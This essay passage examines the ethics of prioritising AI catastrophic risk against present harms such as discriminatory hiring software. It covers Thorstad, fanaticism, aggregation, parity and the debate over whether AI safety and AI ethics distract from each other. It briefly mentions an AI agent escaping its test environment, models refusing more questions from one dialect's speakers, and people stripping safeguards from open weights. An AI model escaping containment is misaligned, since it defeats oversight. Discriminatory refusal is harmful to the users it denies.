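Thorstad objects that Bostrom's one-millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is a much bigger change than it looks. Extinction is possible in every century, and humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row for people to live all the lives in Bostrom's scenario. For the chance of that to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many writers who share Bostrom's concern put this century's risk at 15–20%, about 100,000 times higher.

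Another of his papers, *High risk, low reward*, calculates what it is worth to lower the risk in one century. Let each century of human life have the same value, v, and let the risk of extinction, r, be the same in each. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, including this one. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

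(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk adds the same expected amount of future whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the future it protects lasts five centuries on average, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but the future it protects lasts 50 centuries on average, so the gain is also half a century. Removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century.

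The result changes if later centuries are better, for instance because more people live in them, but a higher risk then weakens the argument. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 centuries like ours when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 such centuries when the risk is 20%.

Thorstad applies a similar correction to a real proposal. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved cost between 13 cents and $5. The cost rose to between $50 and $200 when Thorstad included a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, and to between $250 and $1,000 when he assumed that the money lowered the risk in this century only. The best global health programmes save a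 year of life for about $100, so the proposal may still be worthwhile, but it is no longer far better value than the alternatives.

Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion can reply that the risk is high now but will fall, an idea Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who called the present a "time of perils". If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 1 in 10,000, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, but if the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after a weekend, she should do all she can to survive, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

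Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, it falls because richer societies have more to lose and spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could steer one towards it. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period.

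However, the safer future can matter a lot even if it is unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites Beckstead's view that it is overconfident to think humanity very unlikely to survive for a billion years. If the two-century time of perils has a 10% chance of being right and a permanent 20% risk has the other 90%, the same cut is worth (0.1 × 160) + (0.9 × 0.1), or about 16 centuries. Thorstad's models are good evidence that Bostrom's conclusion depends on guesses about the distant future, but they don't refute that conclusion.

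### Tiny chances of vast value

If the chance of a long, safe future is one in a trillion instead of 10%, Bostrom's argument relies heavily on the third premise. Wilkinson (2022) tests that premise in *In defence of fanaticism* with a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of making it possible to create infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research, which many people find absurd. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism.

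Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it, such as having to turn down attractive trades. In his example, a person who can save one life for certain receives a series of offers, each of which multiplies the number of lives at stake by ten and the chance of saving them by 0.99. Every offer looks better than the one before. After 1,000 offers, the chance has fallen to about 1 in 23,000, and further offers can make it as small as you like. If she prefers saving the one life for certain to the final gamble, she must refuse one of these offers, even though it would let her try to save ten times as many lives with almost the same chance of success.

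Wilkinson adds that opponents of fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events that nobody can affect. For instance, if they hold that an extra life counts for less the more good lives there have already been, someone deciding where to donate would need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

These are good reasons not to ignore every probability below a fixed threshold, but they don't make tiny probabilities easier to estimate. If the disease programme lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁸, Bostrom's figure of 100 million expected lives saved falls to 10,000, and the official could not find evidence to show which probability is right. The hiring programme might also change the chance of extinction by a similarly tiny amount, perhaps by keeping a talented virologist in work, so she would have to guess both effects before comparing the programmes.

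### Limits on adding up small harms

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek rejected adding up harms across different people. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs the whole dose or five people who need a fifth each. He said he would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. He argued that each person stands to lose only their own life, so nobody suffers five deaths.

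That is hard to accept when there are a million people on one side. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) supports a narrower limit with the case of Jones, who has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Nobody can rescue him without interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, however many people are watching. The argument has three premises:

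1. We must be able to justify a choice to each person it affects, taken one at a time.
2. No viewer would lose anything close to what Jones would suffer.
3. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance, so there is nobody to whom we would have to justify causing it.

Comparing people one at a time can also give the wrong answer, since it seems to require saving one person from death over saving any number of others from being permanently bedridden. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a rule to avoid this. As *On Limited Aggregation* explains it, a person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she is. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Under this rule, we add up the relevant claims and choose the option with the larger sum. Saving enough people from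 being permanently bedridden can therefore outweigh saving one person from death, but sparing football fans disappointment cannot, however many fans there are.

Voorhoeve's rule also has awkward results. One example is a choice between saving ten people from losing a leg and saving 1,000 people from losing a finger. If losing a finger is serious enough to count against losing a leg, and losing one leg is as bad as losing 20 fingers, the rule favors the 1,000, because 1,000 is more than 10 × 20. But if one person who will otherwise die is added to each group, the fingers no longer count, because losing a finger is too minor to weigh against a death. The rule then favors the other group, even though both groups gained the same claim. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends limits on adding up harms against a related objection by Joe Horton, who considers it fatal to such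 limits.

A wrongful rejection can cost someone months of pay, but it is probably too small a harm to be relevant to a death. If so, 20 million rejections could not outweigh one death, and the official's rate of 500 to one would be a mistake. Limits on adding harms together would then favour the disease programme. This may surprise anyone who expected such limits to stop the huge numbers in arguments about catastrophe from outweighing the claims of discrimination victims.

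### Outcomes or prospects?

The choice between the two programmes involves risk, rather than certain deaths on one side and certain job losses on the other. The strength of a person's claim therefore depends on whether we judge it by the outcome or by that person's chances beforehand.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, considers a virus that will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If the government judges by outcomes, it should choose the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children will die under the second and death is much worse than a limp. If it judges by prospects, it can tell each child's parents that it is reasonable to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to avoid a certain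 limp. Frick defends judging by prospects, which favours the second vaccine without adding together different children's claims.

Critics reply that this makes too much depend on what the government knows. With the second vaccine, 1,000 children would die whether or not anyone could identify them beforehand. But if a genetic test could identify them, they would face certain death, and the government would have to choose the first vaccine.

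*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that judging by outcomes makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify. Building a motorway, for example, will predictably kill someone. But the paper warns that judging by prospects may give the same answer as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In Frick's case it does, because every child faces the same trade-off. Judging by prospects differs from cost-benefit analysis when separate groups benefit from separate policies.

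Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would lower the risk of a fatal catastrophe for 100 million people from ten in ten million to five in ten million. It would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with about ten for the treatment. But each patient would gain almost a whole life, while each of the 100 million would gain a one-in-two-million better chance of survival. If the strength of a person's claim depends on how much their prospects improve, each patient's claim is far stronger than that of anyone in the larger group. Curran argues that most projects to help people in the far future have the same weakness, because they improve each future person's chances only slightly.

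The government's choice has the same structure once we add some detail. Suppose all the pandemic deaths would occur in a country of 50 million people, 500,000 of whom are applying for jobs. The disease programme lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 50,000. If one death counts as much as 500 wrongful rejections, that reduction is worth 0.01 rejections to each person. The hiring programme lowers each applicant's risk of a wrongful rejection by four percentage points, which is worth 0.04 rejections. Each applicant gains four times as much from the hiring programme as from the disease programme. Under a rule that gives priority to the strongest individual claim, the government should choose the hiring programme, although the disease programme's total benefit is 25 times as large.

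Voorhoeve's rule could favour either the disease programme or the hiring programme when applied to these prospects. If a claim a quarter as strong as an applicant's is relevant, the claims of 50 million people outweigh the applicants' claims. If the chance of the pandemic were 1 in 100,000, each person's claim to the disease programme would be 1/400 as strong as an applicant's claim to the hiring programme, and would probably not be relevant.

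Curran says that those who judge by outcomes should discount each claim according to how much the policy changes the chance of the harm. In Frick's vaccine case, the children's risks are independent of each other, so some deaths are practically certain. In the pandemic case, a million people might die, but there is a 99.9% chance that nobody does. If a death is as bad as 500 rejections, its claim counts for a thousandth of that, or half a rejection, which is less than one rejection that the hiring programme will certainly prevent. A rule that follows the strongest claim would then favour hiring over the disease programme even when judging by outcomes.

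### Rights and disadvantage

Another objection to the official's exchange rate is that discrimination is a wrong and not just a loss. The argument runs:

1. Rejecting someone because of her race, age or dialect violates her right to equal treatment.
2. Larger benefits to other people don't justify violating a right.
3. Discrimination falls mainly on people who are already disadvantaged, which makes it worse.
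4. So a government may not leave discrimination in place because the money would do more good elsewhere.

The second premise has a long history. John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override, and Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps".

The argument is strongest against a government that discriminates. A health ministry may not quarantine one ethnic minority just because that is the cheapest way to slow a disease. If the screening software that wrongly rejects people belongs to the government, the government should stop using it, even if the disease programme would save more lives.

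That argument is harder to apply to the hiring programme, which pays for inspectors to stop private employers from discriminating. A right not to suffer discrimination doesn't determine how many inspectors a government should hire. Every country leaves some crimes unsolved and some unfair dismissals unpunished, because police and courts also cost money. If governments had to prevent every rights violation before spending on anything else, they would have no money left for hospitals.

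The people who would die in the pandemic also have claims. Most people would say that a government owes its citizens some protection from deadly diseases, particularly one that somebody engineered to kill. An official who turned down the disease programme would have to justify that choice to the victims, and telling them their deaths were unlikely would answer only part of their complaint. Many of them may also be disadvantaged, since people with crowded homes and poor healthcare tend to suffer more in epidemics.

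Disadvantage could still matter as an extra weight. If the official counted each wrongful rejection as three times as bad because of whom it happens to, a death would equal about 167 rejections instead of 500. When the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, this wouldn't be enough to favour the hiring programme, because 167 is still above the break-even point of 20. It would be enough when the chance is 1 in 25,000, because the break-even point is then 500. She would have to give the same extra weight to pandemic deaths among disadvantaged people.

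Past injustice is another reason to give the hiring programme some priority. Thorstad includes duties of repair among the possible objections to putting existential risk first. If a government once barred a minority from skilled jobs, it owes that minority something it doesn't owe to everyone. Similarly, someone who owes a friend $100 can't refuse to repay it because a charity would do more good with the money. But this duty is limited, and it doesn't require the government to spend everything it has on one programme.

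### When there is no exact exchange rate

The official may find, after thinking hard, that she can't say how many wrongful rejections are as bad as a death. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that in some hard cases there is no exact answer to find. One of her examples is the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Her small-improvement argument can be applied to the two programmes, with the chance of a pandemic fixed at 1 in 25,000:

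1. Neither programme is better than the other.
2. A hiring programme that prevents 20,100 rejections is better than one that prevents 20,000.
3. The improved hiring programme is still not better than the disease programme.
4. If the original programmes had been exactly equal, the improvement would have made hiring better.
5. So the original programmes were not equal either.

Many philosophers would conclude that the programmes are incomparable. Chang says this assumes that two things are comparable only if one is better or they are equal. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par". Her chaining argument starts from a much worse disease programme, which prevents a thousandth of an expected death. The hiring programme is clearly better than this one, so the two are comparable. If we improve the disease programme in tiny steps, it is hard to believe that any single step could make it incomparable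 with the hiring programme.

One objection is that the official doesn't know the correct rate. If it were 490 or 510, one programme would be better, but she might not be able to tell which, even with an extra 100 rejections. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang denies that her cases involve this kind of ignorance. That is hard to prove, especially here, where people really don't know the chance of a pandemic. The argument works only if the official would still hesitate after learning every relevant fact.

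Whatever the explanation, she can still rank some options without an exact exchange rate. She might be sure that a death is worse than 100 rejections and less bad than 1,000, but unable to narrow the range. If the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the break-even point of 20 is below her range, so the disease programme is better. If it is 1 in 100,000, the break-even point of 2,000 is above her range, so the hiring programme is better. If it is 1 in 25,000, the break-even point of 500 is inside her range, and neither programme ranks above the other.

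According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes a similar middle position on gambles that offer a tiny chance of vast value. In this position, a person's preferences are incomplete, so they need not be for or against such a gamble.

A partial ranking can lead to bad decisions if officials forget what they have already turned down. One official might swap the improved hiring programme for the disease programme, since neither ranks above the other, and her successor might swap the disease programme for the original hiring programme. Each swap looks acceptable, but together they leave 100 more people wrongly rejected.

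### One choice under each view

This table uses the 1-in-1,000 pandemic in the country of 50 million people, with 500,000 job applicants. One death counts as 500 rejections unless the table gives another rate.

| View | Programme it favours | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, including future lives | Disease, if it lowers the risk of extinction even slightly | A comparable effect of the hiring programme on extinction |
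| Expected value, only people alive now | Disease | A pandemic less likely than 1 in 25,000 |
| Strongest single claim, judged by outcomes | Disease | Discounting each death by its probability |
| Strongest single claim, judged by prospects | Hiring | A pandemic more likely than 1 in 250 |
| Voorhoeve's rule, judged by prospects | Disease, if a claim a quarter as strong is relevant | A stricter test of relevance |
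| Preventing rights violations comes first | Hiring | An equally strong right to protection from the pandemic |
| Extra weight for disadvantaged people | Disease | Counting each rejection as more than 25 times as bad |
| Partial ranking, with a death worth 100 to 1,000 rejections | Disease | A pandemic less likely than 1 in 5,000 |

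## Whether attention to one kind of harm takes it from the other

An official can choose between a hiring programme and a disease programme only if both proposals reach her desk. Some AI ethics researchers say that talk of human extinction stops problems like unfair hiring from getting that far. People call this the distraction argument, but it combines four separate claims:

- the public worries about extinction and forgets present harms;
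- funders move research money from present harms to catastrophes;
- lawmakers regulate imagined future systems and leave existing ones alone;
- stories about all-powerful AI flatter the companies that sell it.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, voters might worry about both kinds of harm while a foundation moves its whole AI budget to work on one of them.

### The complaint and its reverse

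The argument became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who objected to the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their statement that the letter's fearmongering and hype steer the discussion to "the risks of imagined 'powerful digital minds'". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that "ignoring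 active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. In their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they argue that the people pursuing this goal use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI's promoters and people who warn of extinction are both "propping up this vision of AI with supreme capabilities".

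Other critics are mainly concerned with regulation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, argue that speculation about existential risk gets in the way of regulating AI's harms. They would rather study how organisations use AI than the worst it could do. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take a milder position. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both undermine AI governance.

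Writers who worry about existential risk also complain, though more about dismissal than about lost money. *Big bang, low bar* responds to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It objects that such critics want to push extinction "aside, or into the distant future".

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes another objection to ethics research, that engineers may not be able to work out from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. The objection is sometimes fair. For example, changing a model won't reopen a welfare office's telephone line. But the four-fifths test for hiring software is a simple calculation, and a developer can act on the result.

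The usual reply to the claim about flattery is that a warning can be convenient for a company and still be true. A drug company can profit from fear of a real disease. The company's interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't sell the drug.

A more direct reply to the whole argument is that people who start to worry about one danger from AI become more willing to worry about others. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues this, partly from experiments by two political scientists in Zurich.

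### Does reading about extinction reduce other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

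The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants in that experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

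This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination, at least straight away. But the participants read the existential headlines on top of whatever else they read that week, while a newspaper has limited space. If an editor prints five stories about extinction instead of five about hiring software, readers may never hear about the hiring software. The study couldn't detect this effect because it compared people who read existential headlines with people who read none.

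The experiments also can't test the claims about money and law, because they measure worry, which doesn't have to be divided between dangers as a budget does. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't give $9 million to each. Hoes makes only a limited claim in a University of Zurich news item, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

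People who want action against catastrophes may even do better by talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They say warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public mobilisation. However, someone who fears for her job won't necessarily support spending to prevent engineered diseases.

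### Money and law

Grants from the Ford Foundation, a large American funder, are some evidence against a sudden collapse in funding for ethics groups. In 2021, the foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, after months of news about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. But these grants cover only two recipients of one foundation, and both might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Testing this properly would require following many funders for several years and finding out where new money for safety research came from.

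A test of whether attention to one kind of harm takes it from the other would have to measure amounts of attention, not just shares. Suppose a parliament spends ten hours a year on AI, all of them on discrimination. Then the risk of extinction gets into the news, and the parliament spends 30 hours on AI, 20 of them on catastrophes. Discrimination's share has fallen from 100% to 33%, but it still gets ten hours. The other 20 may have come from subjects unrelated to AI, such as fisheries. If the total had stayed at ten hours, any time spent on catastrophes would have come out of the time for discrimination.

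The record on government policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers to national security. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

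In September 2026, California passed laws on both social harms and catastrophic risks, so a legislature can deal with both in the same month. The two could still compete for attention, since there would be no record of bills that nobody had time to write. The closest thing to a documented case of social harms losing out is the European Union's decision to leave discrimination off its list of mandatory risks while including loss of control. But that dispute was largely about a legal definition, and officials might have made the same choice if nobody had mentioned extinction.

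### How much the two fields engage with each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined whether researchers in AI ethics and AI safety respond to each other's concerns. They had a language model score papers on how directly they engage with the disagreements between the fields and how far they integrate the other field's concerns. Of their 3,555 papers, 19 had no full text. The other 3,536 divide as follows.

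| How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Places its concerns alongside its own | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Integrates its concerns | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Rejects its framing | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the ethics and safety papers, 95.4% do not engage with the other field. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers are more likely than ethics papers to mention the other field's concerns without discussing them in depth, but also more likely to integrate them. All these differences rest on small numbers of papers. For example, 26 ethics papers and six safety papers reject the other field's framing.

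The 95.4% figure includes many papers that mention the other field in passing. It is also weak evidence of distraction, because specialists can ignore another field without taking funding from it. A paper on dialect bias need not discuss biological weapons, just as a paper on asthma need not discuss malaria.

The classification is uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three small groups and 100 of the rest. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration at first. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own labels, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, so the final scores are not an independent check. If the model was wrong about just 2% of the 3,373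 papers it classed as not engaging, it missed about 67 engaging papers, compared with the 163 it found.

Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Chains of co-authors between the two fields are also longer than they would be by chance. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are random.

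Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people connect the two fields has less support. The best-connected 5% of researchers lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 86.4% when the labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some researchers have many co-authors. About half of the researchers in the network had used keywords from both fields, so the fields are hardly separate. The sample leaves out preprints, where much of the newest safety research appears.

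### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want ethics and safety researchers to work on problems they already share. One is whether tests of AI measure what they are supposed to. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a word like "not".

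Both fields also face the problem that systems with the same parts can fail together. One flawed model can reject the same applicant at ten companies, and one security flaw can expose ten banks to the same attack. A research team could study both by counting how often systems built on the same model fail on the same input. Only six of the 163 papers that engage with the other field address this problem.

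Roytburg and Miller propose a test that a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. If a developer made a model safer by having it refuse more questions from speakers of one dialect, the model would fail.

This work needs engineers, but research that combines the two fields has so far mostly addressed questions about values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that none of the 59 papers that integrate the fields dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about 20% of the papers that don't engage with the other field. Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of existential risk offers more theoretical common ground.

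### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In 2021, the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed the less demanding goal of agreeing on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For example, two voters can support the same nature reserve, one because she thinks a rare frog there has a right to exist and the other because the frog's skin might contain a useful drug.

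The dispute over the pause letter shows why this is both promising and hard. Gebru and her colleagues agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking AI-generated media so that people can recognise it, but they rejected the letter because of the reasons it gave for them.

Incident reporting is a good candidate for this kind of agreement. Suppose a law requires organisations that run large AI systems to tell a regulator when a system wrongly denies someone a benefit, injures someone or gets around its restrictions. The law would require a city to report that its benefits chatbot misreads questions in a minority dialect, and a developer to report that an agent had escaped from a test. Someone who cares only about unfair treatment and someone who cares only about extinction could both support this law. Both would want investigators with the power to demand records, and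 protection for employees who speak up.

They would probably disagree about which incidents to include. If the law covered only incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the regulator would hear about neither the chatbot nor the agent. If it covered every wrong answer, the regulator might get a million reports a year. Fifty staff who each read 20 reports a day could review about 220,000 a year, and the report on the escaped agent might be among the 780,000 left unread. The law could avoid this by requiring a report within days when a system escapes, and a count of ordinary errors every three months.

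Reports will still miss harms that nobody notices, such as the chatbot's wrong answer to the woman who then never applied for housing benefit. Outside audits could find some of these harms. An auditor with access to the city's system could ask it the same questions in two dialects and compare the answers. At a developer, the same auditor could run that comparison and also test whether an agent can escape its test environment.

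Only one of the 21 ethics papers that integrate the two fields discusses public oversight, compared with 13 of the 38 safety papers that integrate them. Oversight should be easy common ground, because ethics researchers have done a lot of work on auditing methods. Seven of the 26 ethics papers that reject the safety field's framing also discuss public oversight, so some of the sharpest critics are interested in the same oversight institutions.

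### Where the aims conflict

Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is much harder to agree on. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run, study and change the model.

François and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights makes AI safer, because outsiders can examine the model and people from more cultures can help oversee it. Some measures of safety, for example, require the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which companies with closed models often don't provide. A community group could also adapt an open model to the dialect that the benefits chatbot misreads, and an unexpected update from the developer couldn't undo its work. Publishing weights also spreads power, which should appeal both to people who fear an AI-backed dictatorship and to people who object to the dominance of a few companies.

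But a criminal can download the same file and train the safeguards out of it, and nobody can recall the file once it is released. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can block him, or repair a fault for all its users at once. This difference matters much more for a model that can break into well-defended computer systems or help someone make a pathogen than for one that can only write letters.

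The two sides can't settle this by agreeing on what to do and leaving out their reasons, because they want opposite things and the developer can do only one of them. François and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where an American government agency says experts generally think that open tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of them anyway. The comparison is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can update an immune system as quickly as a web browser.

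A developer could compromise by first letting approved outsiders study the weights on secure computers, then publishing them if nobody finds a serious danger. The auditor could then investigate the dialect problem without criminals getting the weights. But someone would have to decide whom to approve, and a small community group is less likely to be approved than a university. If the developer then decided not to publish, the group would lose the model it had adapted.
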